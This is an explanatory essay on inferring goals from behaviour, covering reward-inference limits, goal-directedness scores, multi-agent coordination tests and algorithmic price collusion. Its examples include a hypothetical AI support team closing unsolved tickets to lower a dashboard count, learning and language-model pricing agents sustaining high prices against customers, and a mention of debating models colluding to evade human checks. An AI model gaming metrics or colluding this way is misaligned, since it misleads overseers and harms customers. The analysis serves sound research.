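Imagine 1,000 offices that do the same job. In 50 of them someone in charge wants delay, in 600 the work is hard, and in 350 nobody is paying attention. Suppose a lasting backlog develops in 90 per cent of the first group, 50 per cent of the second and 60 per cent of the third. An inventor then writes to every office with a backlog to offer a new claim form that costs almost nothing and would halve the wait. Some offices read the letter and refuse, some never answer, and the rest adopt the form.

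| | All offices | Lasting backlog | Refuse the form | Never answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone wants the delay | 50 | 45 | 36 | 9 |
| The work is hard | 600 | 300 | 15 | 15 |
| Nobody is paying attention | 350 | 210 | 21 | 147 |
| Total | 1,000 | 555 | 72 | 171 |
| Share where someone wants the delay | 5% | 8% | 50% | 5% |

An observer who knows only about the backlog should raise the probability that someone wants it from 5 per cent to 8. A lasting failure is likely if someone wants it but also fairly likely if no one does, so it multiplies the odds of a motive by only about 1.7. The refusal multiplies them by about 11, because nearly all offices that are merely overworked would welcome the form.

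Silence is much weaker evidence of a motive than refusal is. Among the offices that never answer, the share with a motive falls back to 5 per cent, and in 86 per cent nobody is paying attention. Critics often say that an organisation "refused to act" without checking whether anyone there read the proposal.

The remedy also has to be as easy to adopt as it looks. If the form doesn't work with the computers in many overworked offices, and 30 per cent of overworked offices refuse it instead of 5, the share of refusals that come from offices wanting delay drops from 50 per cent to 24. The starting estimate matters too. A critic who initially thought that one office in five wanted delay, and kept the other figures in proportion, would be 83 per cent sure of that motive after a refusal. Two people can follow the same rule, see the same refusal and still disagree, but they can at least find out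 whether they disagree about the evidence or about how common bad motives are.

### The same behaviour with the opposite goal

The benefits example assumed that offices are reasonably good at getting what they want, so an office that wants delay will usually refuse a remedy for it. The calculation can't be done without some assumption of this kind.

Alexander gives the example of a student who writes every term paper the night before and gets terrible grades. Some self-help gurus would say he secretly wants to fail, perhaps to rebel against a strict father. Alexander thinks the cause is more often hyperbolic discounting, which means giving far too much weight to the immediate future. The bad grades could therefore mean that the student wants to fail and is good at getting what he wants, or that he wants to pass and is bad at planning.

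*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't settle such questions. It splits an agent into a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, represents what the agent wants by scoring each action in each situation. The planner, p, includes all the agent's skill and biases. It turns a reward function into a policy, π, which lists what the agent does in every situation. So p(R) = π, and the observer has to work back from π to p and R.

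Their first result is that any reward function at all fits any policy. The proof takes one line, since there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces π regardless. A more troubling result concerns opposites. Define the reversed planner, −p, as the one that treats every reward function as if it were its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). If it receives the negative reward function, the two minus signs cancel:

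(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Suppose a benefits office refuses the new form. Two opposite goals could produce that refusal. The office may want delay and be competent, in which case it scores refusing at +1 and adopting at −1 and chooses the action with the highest score. Or it may score refusing at −1 and adopting at +1 because it wants speed, but always choose the action with the lowest score.

Further testing doesn't help, because the policy already covers every situation, including every disturbance an observer could arrange. Even the thermostat that holds a room at 20 degrees might have the goal of avoiding 20 degrees and make the wrong choice every time. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the 2017 paper's authors, explains that when two hypotheses make identical predictions, no data can change their relative probability. The matching columns in the table above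 would therefore keep the same proportions throughout.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

When two theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The program for the reversed pair is the original program plus two minus signs, so it is barely longer. Preferring the simpler description therefore doesn't distinguish an agent's goals from their opposites.

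A preference for simplicity may even favour absurd answers. One very simple pair combines a planner that always picks the highest-scoring action with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. This is the definitional reading of the maxim in mathematical form: the agent wants to do exactly what it does, and never fails. In another simple pair, the agent wants nothing and follows its policy.

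Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of a person would be much longer than these, because it has to record which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account would have to include this as a bias, along with its size, which seemed to be larger for chocolate than for wine. This part of their argument is weaker than the part about minus signs. They call it mostly qualitative, and an account can be long and still be the shortest one that produces the behaviour. Even if the sensible account were the shortest, its reversal would be almost as short.

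### Assumptions that would help

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about what agents are likely to want or what counts as acting reasonably, which observation alone can't supply. People often agree about each other's aims and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. The weak assumption that a system seldom has the goal of avoiding a result it reliably brings about is enough to dismiss the reversed thermostat. But observers shouldn't assume perfect competence. Armstrong and Mindermann warn economists who infer preferences from choices that failing at an achievable goal "does not imply that failure was desired".

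A common compromise is to assume that agents make mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) found that when an agent is still learning to act well, an observer can't in general infer more than its preferred action in each situation. If the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality, a precise version of this compromise, it can also estimate how much the agent values its other options, within a known margin of error. The paper concedes that Boltzmann rationality is not a realistic model of human limitations.

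Alternatively, the observer can assume the goal and infer something else. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a player serving in a game who gets a reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. With the goal fixed, a researcher can use the player's choices to infer his beliefs about his chances. Alexander does much the same when he assumes that armies want to win. That assumption is reasonable for most armies, but it can't count as evidence that a particular army wants to win.

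Interventions help when the observer has a specific idea of how the agent might go wrong. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a player who chooses repeatedly among something like slot machines while an observer sees only the choices. If a machine pays out half the time but the player notices only four wins in five, he perceives a payout rate of 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent. He then behaves exactly like an unbiased player at machines that really pay out at the rates he perceives, so the observer cannot tell the two players apart by watching, however long it continues.

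A different player has a confirmation bias, so the surer he is of a machine, the more he discounts its losses. If he is already sure enough, an observer can expose the bias by rigging the machine to pay nothing for a while, because an unbiased player would give up and the biased one would keep playing. This test doesn't work on the player who merely misses some wins, since he sees a run of losses as anyone else would.

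More records of the same kind don't help either. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if the records would look identical in two worlds where a person prefers different actions, any method that uses only those records will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. The paper adds that interventions or reliable statements of what the person prefers could distinguish the two worlds. This is awkward for followers of the maxim, who start by setting such statements aside. They have good reason to distrust an organisation's publicity, but a private memo that its managers never expected outsiders to read may reveal the organisation's goal even when ten more years of results could not.

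An observer can also look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. She will win unless Bob has four tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting confidently. She calls, perhaps because she wants the money and is relying on the odds, or perhaps because she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win and thinks his confidence means he has the tens. If her decision procedure estimates her chances from the cards, she wants the money; if it estimates them from Bob's manner, she wants to flatter him. The observer still has to be sure that the parts of the procedure are labelled correctly.

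Even if we correctly assume that an agent is competent, we can't always predict what it will do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine a medical AI that is trying to cure a disease affected by blood pressure and knows exactly how well each treatment works on its present patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two models of the disease fit everything the AI has done so far, but they imply opposite treatments for the new patients. Someone who knows the AI's goal and trusts its competence still can't tell which treatment it will choose.

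Few disputes about organisations involve an agent that might be achieving the opposite of its aims in everything it does. The critic of a benefits office usually thinks it is competent and wants delay, while its defender thinks it wants speed but is bad at this particular task. They could make progress by looking at how the office handles similar work. If the same staff, using the same computers and doing equally complicated paperwork, take six months to pay a claim but ten days to recover an overpayment, incompetence becomes much harder to believe. If both take six months, the critic can't use this comparison as evidence that the office wants delay.

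## How can one test what a group of AI agents is aiming at?

Comparing two kinds of paperwork gives a rough idea of whether a benefits office aims at delay. AI agents allow more exact comparisons, because an observer can run the same agent a thousand times, change one thing about its situation and run it again. Researchers have used such comparisons to measure how strongly behaviour indicates a goal, starting with single agents.

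### How much better than chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in crediting a system with a goal when doing so helps us predict what it does. Their score is the amount by which a goal predicts a system's choices better than chance does:

score = average of [ln(probability the goal-based model gives to the choice made) − ln(1 ÷ number of options)]

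Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the unit is the nat. If the system makes several choices in a row, their scores add up.

The observer needs a model of how a system with that goal would behave, even if it pursues the goal badly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore build a model for each level of success the system could reach. They use the most random behaviour that achieves that level, so they add no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of success. They then choose whichever model predicts the system's behaviour best.

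In their example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese, which is equally likely to be on its left or its right, and runs one way or the other. Suppose it runs towards the cheese 90 per cent of the time. The best model also gives that choice a probability of 0.9, and chance gives it 0.5, so the score is

0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 = −0.095 − 0.230 + 0.693 ≈ 0.37 nats

A mouse that runs at random scores zero. One that gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always gets it scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options.

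The score measures evidence. If the first mouse makes 20 such runs, its score is about 7.4 nats, which means that the runs are about 1,600 times more probable if the mouse is aiming at the cheese than if it is choosing by coin toss. The score compares the cheese only with coin-tossing, so a high score doesn't rule out other goals.

Suppose another mouse always runs right. Its behaviour is perfectly predictable, but it gets the cheese only half the time, so its score for cheese is zero. The formula therefore distinguishes a habit from a goal, as long as the cheese moves around. If the cheese were always on the right, this mouse would score 0.69.

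A mouse that runs *away* from the cheese 90 per cent of the time also scores 0.37, which is the problem of opposite goals again. MacDermott and colleagues mention the option of giving such a mouse a negative score, which requires assuming that it isn't a mouse that tries to get the cheese and fails.

The score also depends on which outcomes the observer considers. If a goal can refer to the system's own actions, every system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score, as under the definitional reading of the maxim. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in scoring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

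Reaching an easy goal is weak evidence that an agent was aiming at it. In one experiment, an agent crossed a small grid towards a target while wind pushed it towards a cliff. When the target was a single square, the best possible route scored 37.8 nats. When the researchers enlarged the target to between two and four squares, the scores fell to between 16.8 and 21.4, because more routes would have reached it anyway. They also had a computer search for the goal that best fitted the route, and the scores for those goals stayed above 30. The agent always headed for the nearest squares of the target, so a narrower goal than the one the researchers had set explained its route better. An observer who searches for the best-fitting goal may therefore find one that nobody gave the agent and that it has no reason to prefer.

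### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock blocking a pipe doesn't qualify, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

In their example, a mouse stands on ice. It goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Heading right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and heading left gets it with probability 0.30. If someone changes the ice so that the mouse slips with probability 0.75, heading left becomes the better choice, with probability 0.70 against 0.30. If the mouse learns of the change and starts heading left, it was aiming for the cheese, and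 if it learns of the change but keeps heading right, it was not aiming for the cheese.

The same method can distinguish an end from a means. If the experimenter hands out the cheese by lottery, regardless of where the mouse goes, a mouse that cares only about cheese will stop adjusting to the ice, because its position mattered only as a way of getting the cheese.

This criterion is stricter than the older one in that it excludes a thermostat, which would keep switching on a heater even if someone had rewired the heater to cool the room. Kenton and colleagues point out that the designers would have built a different thermostat for such a heater, so the thermostat and its designers together do count as an agent. They apply the same reasoning to most AI systems that learn by trial and error, where the agent is the training process because the system stops adapting once training ends. A language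 model can adapt within a conversation if someone tells it what has changed, but it can't respond to a change it has no information about. A tester who forgets this will wrongly conclude that the model wasn't aiming at an outcome when it only lacked information about the change.

MacDermott and colleagues object that the causal criterion gives only a yes-or-no answer, which can depend on how the analyst draws the causal diagram. They acknowledge that their own score covers only the conditions under which the system was run. They suggest calculating it from behaviour after interventions, which would combine the two methods. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly tests a single language model agent by changing its environment and giving it tasks with several goals. It also probes the model's internal representations.

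### Ten agents and a hidden number

With a group, one must also ask whether the members are acting together at all. Riedl (2025) studied this with a guessing game in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. Ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each name a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents can't talk to each other and don't know how many of them there are. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

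Suppose the target is 187 and each of the ten agents narrows the range by guessing its midpoint. They all say 25, for a total of 250, then 12, 18, 21 and 19, for totals of 120, 180, 210 and 190. They can't reach the target this way, because ten equal whole numbers can't add up to 187. They have to give different numbers to succeed, for example with seven saying 19 and three saying 18.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing midpoints. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. The third kept the personas and told each agent to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

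To detect coordination, Riedl measured synergy, which is information that several things carry together but not separately. If two people toss coins and win a prize when the coins match, neither coin alone tells an onlooker anything about the prize, but the two together settle it. One of the measures was

synergy = I(group error now; group error next round) − sum over agents of I(agent's guess now; group error next round)

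where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The group error is the difference between the total and the target. A positive result means that the state of the whole group predicts its next error better than the separate guesses do when their contributions are added up.

Pooled across hundreds of groups, the results for this measure were positive under all three prompts and very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.02 for the third prompt and far smaller for the others). But only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups passed at the 5 per cent threshold, which is no more than one would expect from luck, so an observer couldn't rely on this measure to judge a single group.

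The prompt that seems to produce the most synergy depends on the test. A second measure, based on pairs of agents, detected synergy in about 32 per cent of the groups. The share was 37 per cent with the plain prompt, 44 per cent with personas and 18 per cent with the instruction to think about others. In a stricter version, which compared the groups with simple programs that always guess midpoints, only the groups told to think about others still showed synergy (p = 0.025).

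The instruction had a clearer effect on alignment. Under the first two prompts, the guesses of any three agents gave almost no information about the group's next error. Under the third, they were informative (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴), and the agents also settled into more distinct roles. Yet the three prompts led to similar success rates. Neither synergy nor overlap between the agents' information predicted success on its own, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). Three other capable models gave similar results, while the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept swinging between too high and too low.

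These experiments show that a prompt can change how a group of language models coordinates, but they don't show how to discover a group's goal, because Riedl had told every agent the goal. Ten agents that secretly cooperated to keep the total wrong could also have shown synergy. Riedl warns against treating the results as evidence of sophisticated thought, since similar structure arises in processes as simple as the spread of a contagion.

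Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, extend the approach to the inside of language models and to people working with AI. They say the investigator must still choose what to count as a part, which outcome to predict and over what period, because the theory doesn't specify these. Beer's observer had to make the same choices. Looking inside the agents may eventually help. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) searches internal representations for signs of alliances, but it tested this method on parts of a single small language model and leaves groups of interacting models to later work.

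### When a group behaves like one agent

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) count a group as a single agent if we can correctly predict what it will do by treating it as one agent with its own goal. The predictions must also hold after someone intervenes on the group's members.

They tried this on five simulated countries with 1,000 citizens in total. The citizens vote on how much their country pollutes, and each cares about both the benefits of polluting and the total pollution worldwide. The researchers changed what citizens wanted, then used a model with only five agents, one per country, to try to predict pollution. They compared the model's errors with those of a forecast that pollution would stay the same.

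| How each country decides | Change in error from treating countries as agents |
|---|---|
| Maximise the citizens' total benefit | 95% lower |
| Take the median vote | 89% lower |
| Let one random citizen decide | 9% higher |

The first result is unsurprising, because under that rule a country's choices have exactly the form the model assumes. The result for the median vote is more informative, since nothing guaranteed that the model would work there. The model is useless when a random dictator decides. Whether the same citizens with the same wishes behave like one agent can therefore depend on how the group combines those wishes.

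Any behaviour fits an agent that wants nothing, so Jørgensen and colleagues count a group as more than a trivial agent only if its behaviour changes in at least one situation. They prove that a group whose members never adjust to anything can't pass this test, provided the observer's summary keeps all the information about what the group is reacting to. For future work, they suggest applying the framework to language models that debate each other so that a human can spot errors, where the danger is that the debaters collude.

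### Three agents and a support backlog

Suppose a company gives three AI agents a backlog of customer support tickets and tells them to clear it. One agent sorts the tickets, another replies to customers, and the third closes tickets. All three can see a dashboard showing how many tickets are still open. After a week that number is falling, but the company finds that 60% of the closed tickets were closed without solving the customer's problem.

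Someone who applied the maxim straight away would say that the team's purpose is to close tickets, not to help customers. There are at least three explanations:

- **The team aims at the count.** Closing a ticket is the quickest way to lower the number on the dashboard.
- **It lacks a tool.** Most of the unsolved tickets need a refund, which none of the agents can issue. The second agent apologises, and the third closes the ticket because there is nothing left to try.
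- **The agents misunderstand one another.** The second writes "done" when it has sent a first reply, and the third takes this to mean that it has solved the problem.

The company can test three changes separately, each on a fresh copy of the team and the backlog. First, it can change the dashboard so that a ticket disappears only when the customer confirms that the problem is solved, and tell the agents about the change. Second, it can give the second agent a refund tool. Third, it can replace the label "done" with two labels, "replied" and "solved". The table shows how many of every 100 closed tickets we might expect to be unsolved.

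| | No change | New dashboard | Refund tool | New labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aims at the count | 60 | 10 | 55 | 60 |
| Lacks a tool | 60 | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| Misunderstands | 60 | 60 | 60 | 10 |

The three teams look the same in the first column, and neither another month of records nor a goal-directedness score would distinguish them. Suppose that whenever a problem remains unsolved, each team closes the ticket at once 90 per cent of the time and keeps working on it the other 10 per cent. Then all three score 0.37 nats for the goal of lowering the count, including the two that aren't aiming for it.

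The three teams' scores differ once the observer includes equal numbers of tickets from the old and new dashboards. Under the new one, closing a ticket early no longer lowers the count. The team that aims at the count now keeps working on 90 per cent of tickets, which is the choice that lowers the count under the new dashboard, so it still scores 0.37. This assumes that the better choice is worth as much under either dashboard. The other two teams still close 90 per cent of tickets early, which lowers the count under the old dashboard but not the new one, so they score zero, like the mouse that always ran right.

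The new dashboard is an imperfect test because the agents can also learn from it what the company wants. A team that had honestly taken "clear the backlog" to mean "close everything" would change its behaviour too. To check for such a misreading, the company could keep the old dashboard and add an instruction that only solved problems matter. If the agents then stop closing tickets early, they had probably misread their instructions. If they carry on until the dashboard changes, they are more likely to be aiming at the count.

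Causes can also combine. If every unsolved ticket both needs a refund and has a misleading label, neither adding the refund tool nor correcting the labels will help much alone, and an observer might conclude by elimination that the team must want the problems to remain unsolved. Three changes make only eight combinations, so the company can test them all, which nobody could do with a ministry. Each combination needs several runs because language models don't answer the same way every time.

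The observer still has to think of the right goal. Suppose the team is aiming to save computing time. It closes tickets early under both dashboards, and the tool and the labels make little difference, so it fits none of the rows in the table. Its score for the count is zero, so the company might decide that it has no goal, even though its score for saving time would be 0.37 if anyone calculated it. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, a lack of evidence for goal-directedness doesn't show that a system has no goal.

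Some goals lead to the same choices in every case. If a manager judges the team only by the dashboard, a team trying to lower the count would handle every ticket the same way as a team trying to please the manager, so the two goals get the same score. To distinguish them, the company would have to tell the agents that the manager no longer looks at the dashboard.

The result also depends on what one counts as part of the system. If the manager rewrites the agents' instructions every time the number stops falling, the goal may belong to the team and the manager together, as with the householder who kept resetting the heating timer.

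### A goal that no member holds

A team may pass all these tests even if none of its agents shares the team's aim. A clear example is the actor-critic, a common design for AI systems that learn from rewards. Its two parts together pursue reward, though neither aims at it. The critic aims to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor aims to pick an action for which the critic predicts a high reward.

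Kenton and colleagues showed that one can describe this system as two agents with different aims or, in less detail, as one agent that wants reward. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that, for a simple version of the system, the second description gives the right predictions when someone changes how actions lead to rewards. If an action starts to yield more reward, the critic raises its prediction for that action, the actor switches to it, and the pair gets more reward.

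A support team could work the same way. Suppose one agent's instructions are to forecast accurately how far each way of handling a ticket would lower the count. A second agent picks the option with the largest forecast reduction, and a third carries it out. When the company changes the dashboard, the forecasts change, then the choices change, and the team still lowers the count. By the causal criterion, the team aims to lower the count, though nobody told any of the agents to do so.

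In this team, the forecaster and the chooser each have an objective, and neither is the team's. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) instead describes planner, executor and reviewer agents in a software team as having no objectives of their own and existing only to serve the collective goal. Developers may think of such teams that way.

To find out what each member is aiming at, the observer has to test them separately. If the observer gives the chooser false forecasts, it follows them even as the real count rises, so it isn't aiming to lower the count. The forecaster turns down a way to lower the count if using it would make its forecasts less accurate.

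## Do AI pricing agents that keep prices high aim to do so?

Economists have run similar tests on programs that set prices for competing firms. In simulated markets, pairs of these programs often end up charging more than competing sellers normally would, although nobody told them to cooperate. Someone applying the maxim would say the purpose of such a pair is to keep prices high.

### Two bakeries

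Suppose two bakeries on the same street each spend $2 to make a pie. The number of pies a bakery sells in a day is 14, minus three times its own price, plus twice its rival's price.

| Price at A | Price at B | A's daily profit | B's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | $27 | $27 |
| $8 | $8 | $36 | $36 |
| $6 | $8 | $48 | $12 |

The competitive price is $5, because when both charge it, neither can gain by changing its price alone. It would earn only $24 at either $4 or $6. Someone who owned both bakeries would charge $8, the monopoly price, because it brings in the most total profit. Two separate owners would also be better off at $8 than at $5, but each could then earn more by dropping to $6.

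Two pricing agents may both stay at $8 if each expects the other to retaliate. Suppose agent A charges $6 for a day, and both then charge $5 for two days before going back to $8. Compared with staying at $8, A makes $12 more on the first day but $9 less on each of the next two, so undercutting leaves it $6 worse off. Economists call a price collusive if sellers keep it above the competitive level through rewards and punishments of this kind, whether or not they have discussed it.

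A customer who sees two shops sell pies at $8 for a year can't tell whether the owners are colluding. Perhaps neither owner has tried $6 and learned that the lower price would be more profitable. Or both may have copied the price from the same trade magazine.

### The forced price cut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, also held that high prices alone don't prove collusion, and looked for the punishments. They used Q-learning, a simple method by which a program learns from trial and error. Each program kept a table of estimates of how much profit each price would bring in each situation. There were 15 possible prices, and the situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so the table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each period the program updated one of them:

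new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α is the speed of learning and δ, usually 0.95, is the weight given to future profit. The programs chose prices at random at first and experimented less over time. They had no information about demand and couldn't communicate. A session normally ended when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods.

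On a scale where competitive profit is 0 per cent and monopoly profit is 100 per cent, the pairs reached between 70 and 90 per cent, depending on the settings. At 85 per cent, each bakery would earn $34.65 a day.

Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to undercut the other for a single period and let both return to their learned strategies. With a unit cost of 1, the competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. In pairs that had settled at 1.78, the rival responded by cutting its price to about 1.54. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the program that undercut its rival made less profit than it would have by keeping its price unchanged.

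This is a perturbation test, like opening the window in the heated room. Two programs that always charge 1.78 would have produced the same prices up to the forced cut, but the rival would have kept charging 1.78 after it.

Calvano and colleagues also tested programs that had no memory or gave less weight to future profit. A program with no memory can't punish a price cut, and the prospect of punishment can't deter one that ignores future profit. Programs without memory earned only slightly more than competitive profits. When δ, the weight given to future profit, was 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16 per cent, and the gaps between the 15 available prices could account for about 12 points of that.

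### Sellers that never learn to undercut

Other researchers think high prices can result from bad learning. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argue that what looks like collusion may come from too little exploration rather than sophisticated strategy. Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024), in *Collusion by mistake*, add that more sophisticated algorithms might increase competition. In their simulations, some of these algorithms exploit the seemingly collusive ones.

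The mistake could arise if the bakeries happen to raise and lower their prices together. Whenever A tries $5, B also charges $5 and A earns $27. Whenever A tries $8, B also charges $8 and A earns $36. A learns that high prices pay better, but never finds out that it could earn $48 by charging $6 while B charges $8. Banchio and Mantegazza call this kind of link "spontaneous coupling" in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022). In one version of their game, the algorithms would have to choose at random about 70 per cent of the time to be sure of learning to compete, far more than is usual in practice.

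Banchio and Mantegazza still count this as collusion, because the outcomes look the same as those of sellers who punish each other but can't observe each other perfectly. Like the maxim, their argument classifies the sellers by results. This is reasonable for measuring how much customers are overpaying, but it doesn't establish what the sellers would do if something changed.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, replied by distinguishing "genuine" from "spurious" collusion. They compared two ways for pricing programs to explore a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and customers willing to pay up to 2. In the first, the programs started by greatly overestimating what every price would earn, and switched prices whenever the result fell short. These programs settled on high prices even without memory, so punishment couldn't be the reason. In the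 second, the programs tried prices at random. Without memory, they nearly always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. With memory and enough weight on future profit, they earned more than 80 per cent of monopoly profit and punished forced price cuts.

The reply shows that high prices in the 2020 design don't require bad learning, but it doesn't show that programs always overcome bad learning soon enough to matter. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, find that programs without memory should reach the competitive price if they explore enough, but that this can take an extremely long time when they put a high weight on future profit. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) also describes Q-learning firms that lock in high prices because they never learn the value of undercutting.

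### What happens after a price rise

If programs respond to a price cut in order to deter undercutting, one might expect them to respond differently to a price rise. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in the 2020 market and tested their responses to both. After one program was forced to cut its price, its rival lowered its own price in 1,013 pairs, much as Calvano and colleagues had found. But when one program was forced to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival also lowered its price in 960 pairs, and prices then returned to normal in the same way.

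Calvano and colleagues discussed an earlier finding of this kind in 2023. They pointed out that some textbook punishment strategies also respond to price rises, but found it puzzling that programs would learn to do so.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso have a simpler explanation, that prices settle in the same place wherever they start, like a marble in a bowl. In 914 of the pairs, prices eventually reached the same resting point, or the same repeating cycle, from all 225 possible situations, so they would return after any disturbance. Pairs of tables filled with random numbers returned to their old prices in 70 per cent of trials, compared with 99 per cent for trained pairs. Training also made the return faster, but a return by itself is weak evidence that the programs had learned a punishment.

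Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this explanation. After some small forced cuts, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again. They thought a mechanical return could hardly explain this. The pattern does rule out prices moving straight back to their earlier level, but two programs following fixed tables can produce almost any path of prices.

In a further test, each program faced an opponent that would keep its price high until undercut, and then charge the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the programs had undercut it, which ended the high prices for good. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each program was trying to keep prices high or had learned to avoid retaliation.

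Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also calculated the best plan for each program against its partner's fixed strategy. A single undercut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, but the best plan would have raised profit by an average of 17.5 per cent. This is hard to reconcile with the 2020 paper's finding that programs typically gave up only 0.2 per cent by not playing their best response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the smaller figure covers only one change of price at a time, though that isn't obvious from Calvano and colleagues' description of their method. Retraining five pairs with the original stopping rule reduced the average gain from the best plan to 10.4 per cent, but five pairs are too few to be conclusive.

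Results for other algorithms are also mixed. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026), faster-learning programs could reach high prices within 50,000 periods. In 36 per cent of simulations, they had learned punishments that made undercutting for one period unprofitable. Where punishments didn't support the high prices, undercutting would typically have been profitable, but only by hundredths of a per cent. An observer therefore can't tell from the type of algorithm alone what keeps a pair's prices high.

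### Sellers that write plans

A language model can start setting prices without long training and can write down its reasons. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, latest version August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods in a market like Calvano's. Each copy could see up to 100 periods of both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits, as well as notes it had written to itself. The researchers told each copy to maximise long-run profit, but didn't tell it how demand worked or that its competitor was a computer.

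Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One warned against actions that "undermine profitability". The other encouraged riskier experiments and mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the profitability wording led to much higher ones, sometimes even above the monopoly price. When they asked models with the profitability wording whether a lower price would usually sell more, the models answered yes all 20 times, so the extra information about sales didn't cause the difference.

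In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the profitability wording. The average price was 1.79, again between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. Average profit was 27.19, 43 per cent of the way from the competitive figure of 22.29 to the monopoly figure of 33.75.

The original GPT-4 sellers wrote 88,419 sentences of plans. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to an early period of a run, erased the seller's notes and inserted a sentence about avoiding a price war. Over 3,024 trials, this raised the next price by an average of 0.039, or about 5 per cent of the monopoly margin. Inserting sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038. Erasing the notes may also have changed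 prices, but it can't explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects.

This is good evidence that the written plans have a small effect on prices, but not that high prices are the sellers' ultimate goal. A baker who avoids a price war may care only about profit and keep prices high as a means to it. When GPT-4 ran a simulated firm with no competitor, it settled close to the most profitable price in all three runs, which fits a goal of profit better than a goal of charging as much as possible.

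Evidence that the sellers punished each other is weaker. Fish and colleagues estimated how each seller's price depended on both sellers' previous prices. With the profitability wording, a seller whose rival had charged 10 cents less charged about 1 cent less in the next period. With the other wording, the response was about a fifth of a cent. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with rewards and punishments, but the estimates describe ordinary price movements rather than forced cuts, and a 1-cent response would not deter many sellers from cutting prices.

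In another experiment, the researchers paired a seller with the profitability wording with one with the undercutting wording. Both still charged more than the competitive price, but the seller with the undercutting wording charged less and earned more. The other seller charged less than it would have against a seller with its own wording, but it didn't lower its price enough to remove that advantage.

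### Other models and other ways of using them

In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine language models in a similar market. In the table, 0 means competitive profit and 1 means monopoly profit.

| Model | Two sellers | Three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 |
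| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 |

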